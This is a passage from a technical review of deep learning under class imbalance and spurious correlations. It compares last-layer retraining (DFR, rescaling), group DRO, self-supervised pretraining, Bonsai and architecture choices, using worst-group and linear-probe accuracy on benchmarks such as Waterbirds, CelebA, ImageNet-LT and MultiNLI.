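Setting τ = 0 changes nothing, and τ = 1 makes all the weight vectors equal in length. With τ = 0.7, accuracy on rare classes rose from 7.7% to 30.7%, higher than with the full refit. Rescaling doesn't change a vector's direction, so many of the original weight vectors for rare classes must already have pointed in a useful direction. The last layer therefore uses these features but gives them too little weight, as Menon and colleagues' results suggested for minority groups.

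Rescaling nearly closes the gap on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of photographs of 8,142 species. A ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs had 75.7% accuracy on frequent species and 61.7% on rare ones before rescaling, and 71.1% and 69.3% after. Many rare species have close relatives among the frequent ones, so features learned for one species may serve another. Class imbalance therefore does not always produce a gap as large as the one on ImageNet-LT.

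### Minority collapse

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a more severe failure, called minority collapse, in which the last layer can no longer tell rare classes apart. "Minority" here refers to rare classes, not minority groups.

They derived it from a simplified model of a network that has trained for a long time. The model keeps the last layer but replaces the rest of the network with free variables, so each training example i of class k has a representation h_{k,i} that the optimization can choose directly. With N examples and K classes, the problem is to minimize

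(1/N) Σ_k Σᵢ ℓ(W h_{k,i}, y_k)

subject to (1/K) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W and (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σᵢ ‖h_{k,i}‖² ≤ E_H

The two constraints limit the average squared length of the weight vectors and of the representations. They stand in for weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

Suppose each common class has n_A examples and each rare class has n_B, and let R = n_A/n_B. As R grows, the angles between the weight vectors of the rare classes shrink. In numerical solutions, these vectors become identical at a finite value of R, and the network then assigns equal probability to every rare class for any input. Fang and colleagues proved the weaker result that the differences between the vectors tend to zero as R goes to infinity.

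Experiments confirmed the effect in VGG and ResNet image networks trained for 350 epochs with weight decay on two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Collapse occurred at a lower R when weight decay was stronger, and a larger number of frequent classes made it worse. Collapse can require extreme imbalance. With seven frequent classes and three rare ones, a ResNet-18 collapsed completely at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and at R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves one or two training images per rare class.

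Accuracy on rare classes is also low at less extreme ratios. On FashionMNIST at R = 1,000, with six images per rare class, test accuracy on the rare classes was between 5.5% and 34.3%, depending on the network and the number of rare classes. Duplicating the rare images during training moved the weight vectors apart and raised these accuracies by 2.6 to 36.9 percentage points. But this retrains the entire network, so it doesn't show whether the extractor or the last layer caused the low accuracy.

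The network may still encode features for rare classes even when their weight vectors collapse. In the simplified model, the representations collapse too, because when two rare classes share a weight vector, the optimization problem is the same for their examples, which therefore get the same h. A real extractor is less flexible because it computes every representation with the same layers. Features those layers learned from frequent classes may still separate two rare ones, and a new last layer could then tell them apart. Fang and colleagues measured the weights and the accuracy but fitted no probe to test this.

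Kang and colleagues' ImageNet-LT network had evidently not collapsed. If the weight vectors of its rare classes had been identical, rescaling would have left them identical, and rare-class accuracy could not have reached 30.7%. The largest class in ImageNet-LT is 256 times the size of the smallest, a ratio far below those at which the ResNet-18 collapsed.

### Training without labels

More direct evidence of weaker features comes from comparisons with self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. In one common form, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. Without class labels, training doesn't push the network to keep only the features that separate frequent classes.

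Yang and Xu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, trained networks on imbalanced images without labels and then continued with ordinary supervised training. On ImageNet-LT, this raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 38.4% to 45.6%. When they also refitted the last layer, as Kang and colleagues had, the label-free training still raised accuracy from 47.3% to 51.3%, so a better-trained last layer cannot account for the whole improvement. For the much smaller ResNet-10, the gain after refitting was only 1.4 points.

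The pretrained networks also train for longer, which confounds this comparison of supervised and self-supervised features. On iNaturalist, Yang and Xu's pretraining raised accuracy after refitting from 65.2% to 68.1%, but Kang and colleagues reached about 68% without pretraining by training for 200 epochs instead of 90. Yang and Xu's theoretical argument also leaves open whether self-supervision itself improves the features, because it assumes that self-supervised training has already found a useful feature.

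In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison by training ResNet-50 extractors, with and without labels, on ImageNet-LT and on balanced ImageNet subsets of the same size. They then froze each extractor and fitted a linear probe on the full, balanced ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, so the probe had plenty of examples of every class.

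| Extractor training | Balanced images | Imbalanced images | Loss from imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.3% | 52.9% | 1.4 points |
| Self-supervised (MoCo v2) | 50.4% | 49.5% | 0.9 points |

The figures are average accuracies over all 1,000 classes for extractors trained on about 116,000 images. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller samples, down to 14,000 images. Across all sizes, imbalance reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points for the supervised extractors and by 0.3 to 1.4 points for the self-supervised ones. The ImageNet probe results have no error estimates, so the individual differences could be noise, but the reduction was larger for the supervised extractors at every size.

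Imbalance hurt the self-supervised extractors less, but the supervised extractor trained on imbalanced images still had the higher probe result at every sample size except the smallest. The self-supervised extractors did better in a separate test, in which Liu and colleagues trained the whole network further on other image datasets.

### When frequent classes do not teach the needed feature

Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a three-class example. Let e₁ and e₂ be two perpendicular directions in the input space, let ξ be random noise, and let q be 0 or 1 with equal probability:

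- frequent class 1: x = e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- frequent class 2: x = −e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- rare class 3: x = e₂ + ρξ

Here τ sets the size of the variation and ρ the size of the noise; this τ is unrelated to the rescaling exponent above. The direction e₁ is enough to separate the two frequent classes. Inputs from both also vary strongly along e₂, but in the same way, so e₂ carries no information about which of the two an input belongs to. However, e₂ does identify the rare class.

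Liu and colleagues proved that, for simple linear networks and sufficiently few rare examples, supervised training learns e₁ and a direction that fits the noise in the rare examples, but almost nothing of e₂. Self-supervised training recovers e₂ almost completely from the frequent classes, because it captures the main directions in which inputs vary, whether or not those directions predict a label.

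Liu and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 to test whether networks trained on imbalanced classes encode features for the rare ones. Five frequent classes had 5,000 images each, in which the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random picture. Five rare classes had 10 images each, with a blank left half and a right half that determined the label. After training, they fitted a probe to 25,000 balanced images of the rare classes. It reached 70.1% accuracy on the self-supervised representation but only 44.3% on the supervised one. A supervised network trained on the 50 rare images alone gave 36.5%, about the same as an extractor with random weights.

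The supervised network had therefore learned little about the right half of the images that a probe could find, even when the probe had thousands of examples. Unlike the bottom half of a Dominoes image, the right half was useless for classifying the frequent classes. Natural classes are rarely so separate. For example, the legs, ears and fur that distinguish common animals from one another also help to describe an okapi. The experiment shows how a network can fail to learn rare-class features, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

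### Comparing the last layer with the features

A new last layer can produce a large gain even when the features are worse than those balanced data would give. The gain depends on how badly the original last layer uses the features, and the remaining shortfall depends on the features themselves. Results for ResNet-50 from the two groups allow a rough estimate of each.

| Images used to train the extractor | Last layer | Average accuracy | Source |
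|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | original | 41.6% | Kang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-LT | refitted on ImageNet-LT | 47.3% | Kang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-LT | refitted on all of ImageNet | 52.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Balanced subset of equal size | refitted on all of ImageNet | 54.3% | Liu and colleagues |

Changing only the last layer accounts for about 11 of the nearly 13 points between the first row and the last. The training details may differ between the two papers. Fitting the last layer to all of ImageNet also uses eleven times as many images as fitting it to ImageNet-LT, and the extra images help frequent classes too. Even so, the third row suggests that the frozen representation holds considerably more information than Kang and colleagues' refit extracted.

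The last step, from imbalanced to balanced features, adds only 1.4 points on average, but the loss on rare classes could be much larger. Kang and colleagues' published accuracies imply that only about one ImageNet-LT class in seven is rare, so if rare classes alone lost ten points, the average would fall by 1.4. Frequent classes have more images in ImageNet-LT than in the balanced subset, so they might also have gained from imbalanced training, and the loss on rare classes would then be larger still. Measuring that loss directly would require applying the same probe to both extractors and reporting its accuracy on rare classes separately.

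### Probing studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives clearer evidence that refitting the last layer helps than it does about the quality of rare-class features. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) starts from networks trained with Balanced Softmax, a loss that corrects for class frequency. Refitting the last layer on the frozen feature extractor still raised accuracy on rare classes on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but lowered it somewhat on frequent classes. Even with a corrected loss, the original last layer evidently did not use all the information that a last layer can extract from the representation.

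The training method also affects the representation. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) compares a new method with three earlier ones that train the extractor by contrasting examples. Linear probes on the imbalanced version of CIFAR-100 reached 47.1% with the new method and between 40.4% and 44.2% with the others. Ordinary sampling was the best of Kang and colleagues' four schemes, but differences this large among newer methods suggest that changes to training other than the sampling scheme can also improve features learned from imbalanced data.

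Evidence from outside image recognition is consistent with Kang and colleagues' results. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks pretrained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Two cell types had only three training examples each. For both types and all three networks tested, a probe on the frozen representation had a higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) than the network's own last layer under any of six training losses. In one network, the probe scored 0.465 on a rare type of brain cell, compared with 0.329 for the last layer. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it trained on part of the labelled test set and was tested on the rest, while the original last layer had no access to those labels.

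According to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), detecting rare diseases with pretrained vision models often requires training some or all of the feature extractor further, and good probe results on carefully prepared benchmarks may overstate how well a frozen representation works in clinical use. These are general observations about practice, not findings from a controlled comparison. The need for further training could be due to the rarity of the disease, to differences between the pretraining images and the medical ones, or to both.

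## Does balanced training improve the features or only the last layer?

On the standard benchmarks, balanced training mainly improves the last layer. Group DRO can raise worst-group accuracy over ERM by more than 20 points on Waterbirds and more than 45 on CelebA, but nearly all of the difference disappears once both networks' last layers are refitted in the same way. This evidence covers methods that give groups or classes equal weight. It is less clear whether methods designed to change the representation produce better features, because few studies have measured them with a comparable probe.

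### One probe for four kinds of training

Izmailov and colleagues trained the same network with ERM, class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO. Class reweighting draws every class equally often, and group reweighting draws every group equally often. Their version of group DRO has an extra term for a group of n_g examples:

min_θ max_g [mean loss on group g + C/√n_g]

The extra term gives small groups even more weight in training, since the loss on a few training examples tends to understate the loss on new ones. Izmailov and colleagues then froze each extractor and applied DFR to it, using the same held-out data for every method. They tuned group DRO for worst-group accuracy on the validation set but did not tune the other three methods this way, so any bias in the comparison should favour group DRO.

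A noisy version of the toy network explains why the probe is needed. Let the representation be (y + σε, a), where ε is standard normal noise, so that a smaller σ means a better core feature. The worst-group accuracies are then:

| Noise in the core feature | Last layer (1, 2) | Probe (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 16% | 84% |
| σ = 0.5 | 2% | 98% |

Halving the noise improves the feature and raises probe accuracy, but it lowers the network's own worst-group accuracy because the background then outweighs the bird more consistently. Changing the last layer from (1, 2) to (1, 0) raises worst-group accuracy from 16% to 84% at σ = 1 but leaves probe accuracy unchanged. So we can't tell from worst-group accuracy alone whether a training method has improved the features.

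The experiments cover the four benchmarks used by Kirichenko and colleagues and two harder image datasets, FMOW and CXR-14. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped into five world regions. Its validation and test images are more recent than its training images. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The spurious feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Because about 95% of the X-rays show no collapsed lung, the measure is AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The reported value is the lower of the AUCs for patients with and without a drain.

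### Results before and after the probe

Each cell gives the worst-group result with the network's own last layer, then the worst-group result after DFR. The last row uses early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best worst-group validation accuracy during training.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW | CXR-14 (AUC) | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
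| ERM | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 31.4 → 41.6 | 68.8 → 71.6 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 |
| Class reweighting | 65.4 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 30.5 → 40.9 | 71.3 → 72.5 | 68.0 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 78.5 |
| Group reweighting | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 31.2 → 41.1 | – | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 |
| Group DRO | 68.5 → 88.2 | 66.3 → 90.4 | 30.2 → 40.3 | – | 70.1 → 71.8 | 70.6 → 80.2 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 33.1 → 42.5 | – | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

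(The main text of the paper gives 68.8% and 90.6% for ERM and early-stopped group DRO on Waterbirds before the probe. CXR-14 has no group labels for its training images, which rules out the group methods.)

On Waterbirds, early-stopped group DRO leads ERM by 22 points before the probe and trails it by about one point afterward. On CelebA, its lead shrinks from 47 points to under two. After the probe, no method beats ERM by more than 1.7 points on any dataset.

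The best group DRO networks also gain almost nothing from a new last layer, so their original last layer must already weight the features about as well as DFR does. The exception is FMOW, where the gain is nine points. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this gain to the reweighting set, which comes from the same later period as the test images and so lets the new last layer adapt to the change over time as well as to the regions.

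On CivilComments, DFR lowered the accuracy of early-stopped group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original last layer is also a linear classifier on the same representation, so probe accuracy understates the quality of group DRO's features by at least three points. Using the higher of each method's accuracies before and after DFR does not change the conclusion, because no method then leads ERM by more than 1.7 points either.

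Balanced training can also make the features worse. On CelebA, probe accuracy was 85.4% after group reweighting, four points lower than after ERM. Sampling the four groups equally repeats each photograph of a blond man about 29 times per epoch, which may encourage the network to memorize these photographs. Early stopping restored probe accuracy to 89.8%, which fits this explanation. Class-balanced sampling carries the same risk for rare classes.

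### Early stopping, weight decay and augmentation

Early stopping often has a large effect on worst-group accuracy. Its effect on the features is much smaller.

| Dataset and training | Own last layer: end of training | Own last layer: early stopping | Probe: end of training | Probe: early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group reweighting | 67.7% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 68.5% | 90.7% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
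| CelebA, class reweighting | 46.1% | 76.8% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, group reweighting | 49.1% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 89.8% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 66.3% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| CivilComments, class reweighting | 63.4% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 76.9% |

In these six cases, early stopping raised the network's own worst-group accuracy by 10 to 35 points, while probe accuracy changed by −1.6 to +4.4 points. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that networks may give the spurious feature more weight late in training while keeping information about the core feature. With ERM, five epochs or fewer were enough for near-optimal probe accuracy on every dataset, and longer training generally neither helped nor hurt it.

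On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tested, about five points below the best, but the highest probe accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs unusually strong weight decay to perform well on Waterbirds and CelebA. The ERM results suggest that strong weight decay helps by making the last layer rely less on the spurious feature. FMOW was the only image dataset on which some weight decay seemed to improve the features.

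Very strong weight decay damages the core feature. On MultiNLI, raising its strength from 0 to 3 lowered probe accuracy for the core feature from 73.8% to 66.0%, and raising it to 10 lowered accuracy to 39.9%. Between strengths 0 and 3, probe accuracy for negation words, a simpler feature, rose from 83.6% to 94.4%.

Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, can damage features too. MixUp trains the network on weighted averages of two images and their labels. It helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on FMOW it reduced probe accuracy from 42% without augmentation to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending highly detailed satellite images makes the task too hard.

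Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of each image with grey, lowered probe accuracy on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is because a rectangle can easily cover the whole bird but rarely the whole background, so training favours the background. In support, they report that the background was slightly easier to decode after Random Erasing (91.8%) than without augmentation (91.4%), but this difference is within the margin of error. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, gave the best probe accuracy on every image dataset, but training without augmentation was competitive on all of them except CXR-14. Changing the architecture or pretraining made a much larger difference than any of these training choices.

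### An independent benchmark

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 networks. Without attribute labels, the three methods with the highest worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, all refitted the last layer. They were DFR, at 66.2%, and two variants of Kang and colleagues' class-balanced refit, at 66.1% and 65.4%. Group DRO averaged 64.5% and ERM 59.9%.

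The benchmark separates several kinds of imbalance. Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core features x_core and an attribute a, such as the background. By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of the probability of label y is then a sum of three terms:

log P(y|x) = log [P(x_core|y) / P(x_core)] + log [P(a|y, x_core) / P(a|x_core)] + log P(y)

A spurious correlation distorts the second term, and class imbalance distorts the third. Attribute imbalance, in which some attribute values are rare, also affects the second term. The fourth kind, attribute generalization, occurs when the test data contain attribute values absent from training. The equation suggests why a new last layer can correct for class imbalance, which adds the same amount to a class's score for every input. The new layer can correct for a spurious correlation in a similar way if the attribute is decodable.

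To separate the effect of balancing on the features from its effect on the classifier, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the feature extractor, the last layer, or both. For each kind of imbalance, they averaged the results over the datasets where it dominates. The figures are percentage-point changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Balanced part | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
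|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, Yang and colleagues' results closely match those of Izmailov and colleagues and cover a wider range of data. But the pattern reverses for attribute imbalance, so Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain kinds of shift.

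That conclusion rests on a gain of 1.1 points, published without an error estimate. The zero in the second row may also have a simpler cause than poor features. Unless otherwise stated, the benchmark doesn't provide attribute labels, so balancing equalizes classes instead of groups. MultiNLI, one of the datasets with attribute imbalance, has three classes of almost equal size, so balancing them has almost no effect. With group labels, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of Izmailov and colleagues' ERM network on MultiNLI by five points.

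The result for attribute generalization is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Both kinds of balancing fail, but no sampling scheme can supply examples of an attribute value missing from the training data, so the failure doesn't show whether the problem is in the extractor or the last layer.

Yang and colleagues also found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a network's predictions of a class that are correct. A new last layer could easily produce this trade-off. If it labels more people as blond, it finds more of the blond men but also mislabels more people with other hair colours. Better features could help the network both find more of the blond men and mislabel fewer other people.

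### Methods designed to change the features

Reweighting leaves the network free to learn whatever features reduce the loss. Other methods try to make it learn additional ones, and Izmailov and colleagues left these for future work. Among them they named a method by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, which the authors also call Bonsai. It works in four steps:

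1. Train a network with ERM, and split the training data into the examples it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from random weights to minimize the larger of the average losses on the two sets, so that it cannot succeed with the first network's features alone.
3. Repeat for a chosen number of rounds, adding the new split to the earlier ones each time.
4. Train a single extractor, with one linear layer per round, to reproduce the predictions of all the networks.

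Zhang and colleagues tested Bonsai on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. Three robust methods for fitting the last layer each reached 69.6% accuracy with a frozen ERM extractor and about 78% with a frozen two-round Bonsai extractor. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ERM's representation was not rich enough on this dataset, contrary to what Rosenfeld and colleagues had claimed for domain generalization.

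The result from Zhang and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a training method can improve on ERM features, but it has two weaknesses. The ERM result had a standard deviation of 10.5 points over five runs, so the eight-point gap is less than two standard errors. The probe also differs from DFR, because they fitted the last layer to the training hospitals. A last layer fitted to balanced data that included the new hospital might have extracted useful information from the ERM representation that theirs did not.

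Their results on a two-class version of ColorMNIST show how much it can matter how the last layer is trained. In the test data, the correlation between colour and label is reversed. On the same frozen Bonsai representation, a last layer trained with ERM reached 35.6% accuracy, while six robust methods reached between 68.4% and 70.4%. A network trained without colour reached 72.1%. ERM evidently gives most weight to colour even when the features are rich.

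A third round of Bonsai reduced accuracy on Camelyon17 to about 73% with the same robust methods, apparently because it found weaker features that the final extractor had to fit into a representation of the same size. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes Bonsai as unstable and computationally demanding, since it trains several whole networks and may lose useful features. The same paper argues that robust training is unlikely to strengthen features that a network learned poorly beforehand, which is consistent with group DRO's small effect on probe accuracy.

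A more recent method acts on the representation and the last layer together. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty to group DRO. Let β be the last layer's weights in a two-class problem. Let Δ_core be the difference between the mean representations of the two classes on the same background, and Δ_spur the difference between the two backgrounds within a class. If the representations in every group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ, and minority examples are almost absent from training, the error on the minority groups is

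Φ((βᵀΔ_spur − βᵀΔ_core) / (2√(βᵀΣβ)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The penalty therefore pushes βᵀΔ_spur down and βᵀΔ_core up, relative to √(βᵀΣβ).

Training can achieve this without improving the features. In the toy representation (y, a), Δ_core is (2, 0) and Δ_spur is (0, 2). With weights β = (1, 2), βᵀΔ_spur is 4 and βᵀΔ_core is 2, so the error is above one half. Changing β to (1, 0) reduces βᵀΔ_spur to zero and leaves βᵀΔ_core at 2, with no change to the extractor. Park and colleagues report only the accuracy of the complete network, so their results do not directly show whether the features improved or only the last layer did.

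Their figures still allow an indirect comparison, because a network's own last layer gives a lower bound on what a linear classifier can extract. One of their experiments used the same set-up as Izmailov and colleagues, so the worst-group accuracies are roughly comparable.

| Dataset | ERM with DFR | Group DRO, early stopping | Embedding regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
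| CelebA | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| CivilComments | 78.8% | 80.4% | 82.9% |

The differences from ERM are small on the image datasets and larger on text. On CivilComments, most of the four-point difference could come from DFR itself, which scored three points lower than group DRO's own last layer. On MultiNLI, DFR scored only 0.2 points lower, so the five-point difference is better evidence of improved features. But published worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI for group DRO alone vary between papers, from 73.5% to 77.7%, and the highest is almost as high as the result with embedding regularization.

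Park and colleagues also plotted the representations of Waterbirds images in two dimensions. The images clustered by background in the ERM network and by bird in their own network. The plots suggest that the penalty changes the representation, but not that it makes the bird easier to decode. If an extractor outputs (y, 3a), where y is the bird and a is the background, its images will cluster by background even though a linear probe can recover the bird perfectly.

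Park and colleagues got their strongest results on a version of ColorMNIST with one group missing from the training data, where embedding regularization reached 59.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 44.1% for group DRO. They argue that DFR fails completely when ERM has not captured the core feature, for example when minority groups are missing. However, they did not test DFR in this experiment, and it had worked well on a Waterbirds feature extractor that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without minority examples.

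## How much do architecture and pretraining matter?

On most benchmarks, architecture and pretraining matter far more than balanced training for how well a network encodes the core feature. Replacing the usual ResNet-50 or BERT with a stronger pretrained network raises probe accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, while balanced training raises it by less than two. However, some of the measured feature quality may not come from training on the task. On Waterbirds, probe accuracy is nearly as high for networks that were never trained on the dataset as for those that were, so probe accuracy there is weak evidence about what ERM learns from biased data.

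### The architecture sweep

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMOW and 40 on CXR-14, and applied DFR to each. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to large vision transformers. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer splits the image into patches and computes each patch's vector from all the others. Most were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, or on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with about 22,000.

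With the original last layers, average accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy. The two rose together on FMOW and, roughly, on CXR-14, but on Waterbirds many networks had a worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy (51%), although its average accuracy (95.45%) was lower than the 96.2% of ConvNeXt XLarge, a recent convolutional network.

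After DFR, the relation was close to linear on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, and the networks with the highest average accuracy also had the highest probe accuracy. This may be because spurious features can raise accuracy only to a limit. On data like the Waterbirds training set, the background alone gives about 95% average accuracy, so a network has to use features of the bird to do better. Before DFR, differences in how the last layers weight the features can hide this relation.

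Average accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between architectures, since it requires no group labels, but it is less useful for choosing between training runs of one architecture. In Kirichenko and colleagues' hyperparameter tests on Waterbirds, two ResNet-50 networks had the same average accuracy, 98.0%, but probe accuracies of 89.5% and 93.1%.

The chest X-rays were the exception to the linear relation. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, CXR-14 contains no healthy patients with a chest drain. Treating the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung therefore never causes a network to misclassify a healthy patient. They also could not build a reweighting set in which the drain and the disease are unrelated, so they fitted the new last layer to all the validation images without balancing them. Fitting the layer this way does not discourage reliance on the drain, and the new layer often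 failed to improve on the original. The result shows that DFR is poorly suited to this dataset, but not that better networks learn worse features from X-rays.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Ghosal and colleagues had reported that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-22k were more robust to spurious correlations than common convolutional networks, with 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without DFR. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k, reached 88.9%, so the transformers' advantage over older convolutional networks probably came from better pretraining or larger size. All the networks in the sweep used the same default hyperparameters, which Izmailov and colleagues describe as suboptimal for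 some transformers, so better tuning might have favoured the transformers.

DFR raised the same ConvNeXt Large from 88.9% to 97.2%, and the ResNet-50 from 68.9% to 91.1%. The stronger network therefore has better features and also relies less on the background before any correction.

Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated their ImageNet background experiment with a vision transformer. Refitting its last layer on images with random backgrounds greatly improved its accuracy on unusual backgrounds and slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their results with a ResNet-50 were broadly similar.

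The choice of network matters at least as much for text. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of DeBERTa, a later language model with a different architecture and pretraining.

| Network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
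| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Changing from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Base raised probe accuracy by 8.5 points, three times as much as changing to BERT-Large. DeBERTa-Base gained only 1.9 points from DFR, compared with 7.7 for BERT-Base, so ordinary training already gives it a last layer nearly as accurate as the one the probe finds.

### Separating pretraining from training on the task

The networks in the sweep learned some features in pretraining and others from the benchmark. To separate the two, Izmailov and colleagues also applied DFR to the pretrained networks before any further training. Only the probe is then trained on the task, using the reweighting set.

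A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% probe accuracy on Waterbirds in this way, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning (further training of the extractor on Waterbirds). Another set of runs in the same paper reached 91.1% after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning adds roughly three to five points. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after. Without fine-tuning, it outperformed a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with group DRO.

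Kirichenko and colleagues removed each kind of training in turn from a ResNet-50.

| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds: own last layer | Waterbirds: probe | CelebA: own last layer | CelebA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Benchmark only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Pretraining matters more for probe accuracy on Waterbirds, while fine-tuning matters more on CelebA. On Waterbirds, removing pretraining lowers accuracy by 39 points, to barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while removing fine-tuning lowers it by four. On CelebA, removing pretraining lowers accuracy by about three points and removing fine-tuning lowers it by fifteen.

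Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the small training set, because it is difficult to learn a useful feature extractor from random weights with only about 4,800 images. CelebA has about 34 times as many. The experiment does not show how much of the failure on Waterbirds is due to the spurious correlation, because it does not include a network trained from random weights on an equally small dataset without that correlation.

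In another test, they fine-tuned the whole ImageNet network on the group-balanced validation images, without using the biased training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Using DFR with the biased Waterbirds training set, which is about nine times as large as the balanced set, improves worst-group accuracy by less than four points over this result.

On MultiNLI, BERT-Base needed both pretraining and training on the task to reach high probe accuracy. With pretraining alone, its probe accuracy was 37.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. A network of the same design trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached 45.4%. With both, probe accuracy was 73.8%. A version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages reached 72%, so the choice of pretraining text mattered much less than whether the model was pretrained at all. DeBERTa-Large's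 probe accuracy rose from 61.8% before training on MultiNLI to 84.8% after.

Training on biased data does not always make the spurious feature easier to decode. On CelebA, gender became less decodable during training for many networks, while Waterbirds and FMOW showed no consistent trend. On MultiNLI, training raised probe accuracy for negation words from 69.9% to 83.6% in BERT-Base, but only from 66.4% to 68.3% in DeBERTa-Large. Probe accuracy for negation was highest, at 94.9%, in the network that had not been pretrained. This may be because a network without language pretraining learns few other features of the sentences that predict the label.

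### Why Waterbirds is weak evidence about ERM

The probe on Waterbirds mostly measures what pretraining supplied, partly because the benchmark overlaps with the pretraining data. Izmailov and colleagues note that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k, so a network pretrained on it has already learned from labelled examples to tell those birds apart. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

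On Waterbirds, the extractor starts at 88% before fine-tuning and the best fine-tuned ResNet-50 reaches 93%, which leaves little room for training methods to differ. ERM and group DRO may have similar probe accuracies there only because neither damages the pretrained features. Fine-tuning adds much more on CelebA and MultiNLI, yet balanced training still improves the result by less than two points, so those datasets are better evidence that balancing does little for the features.

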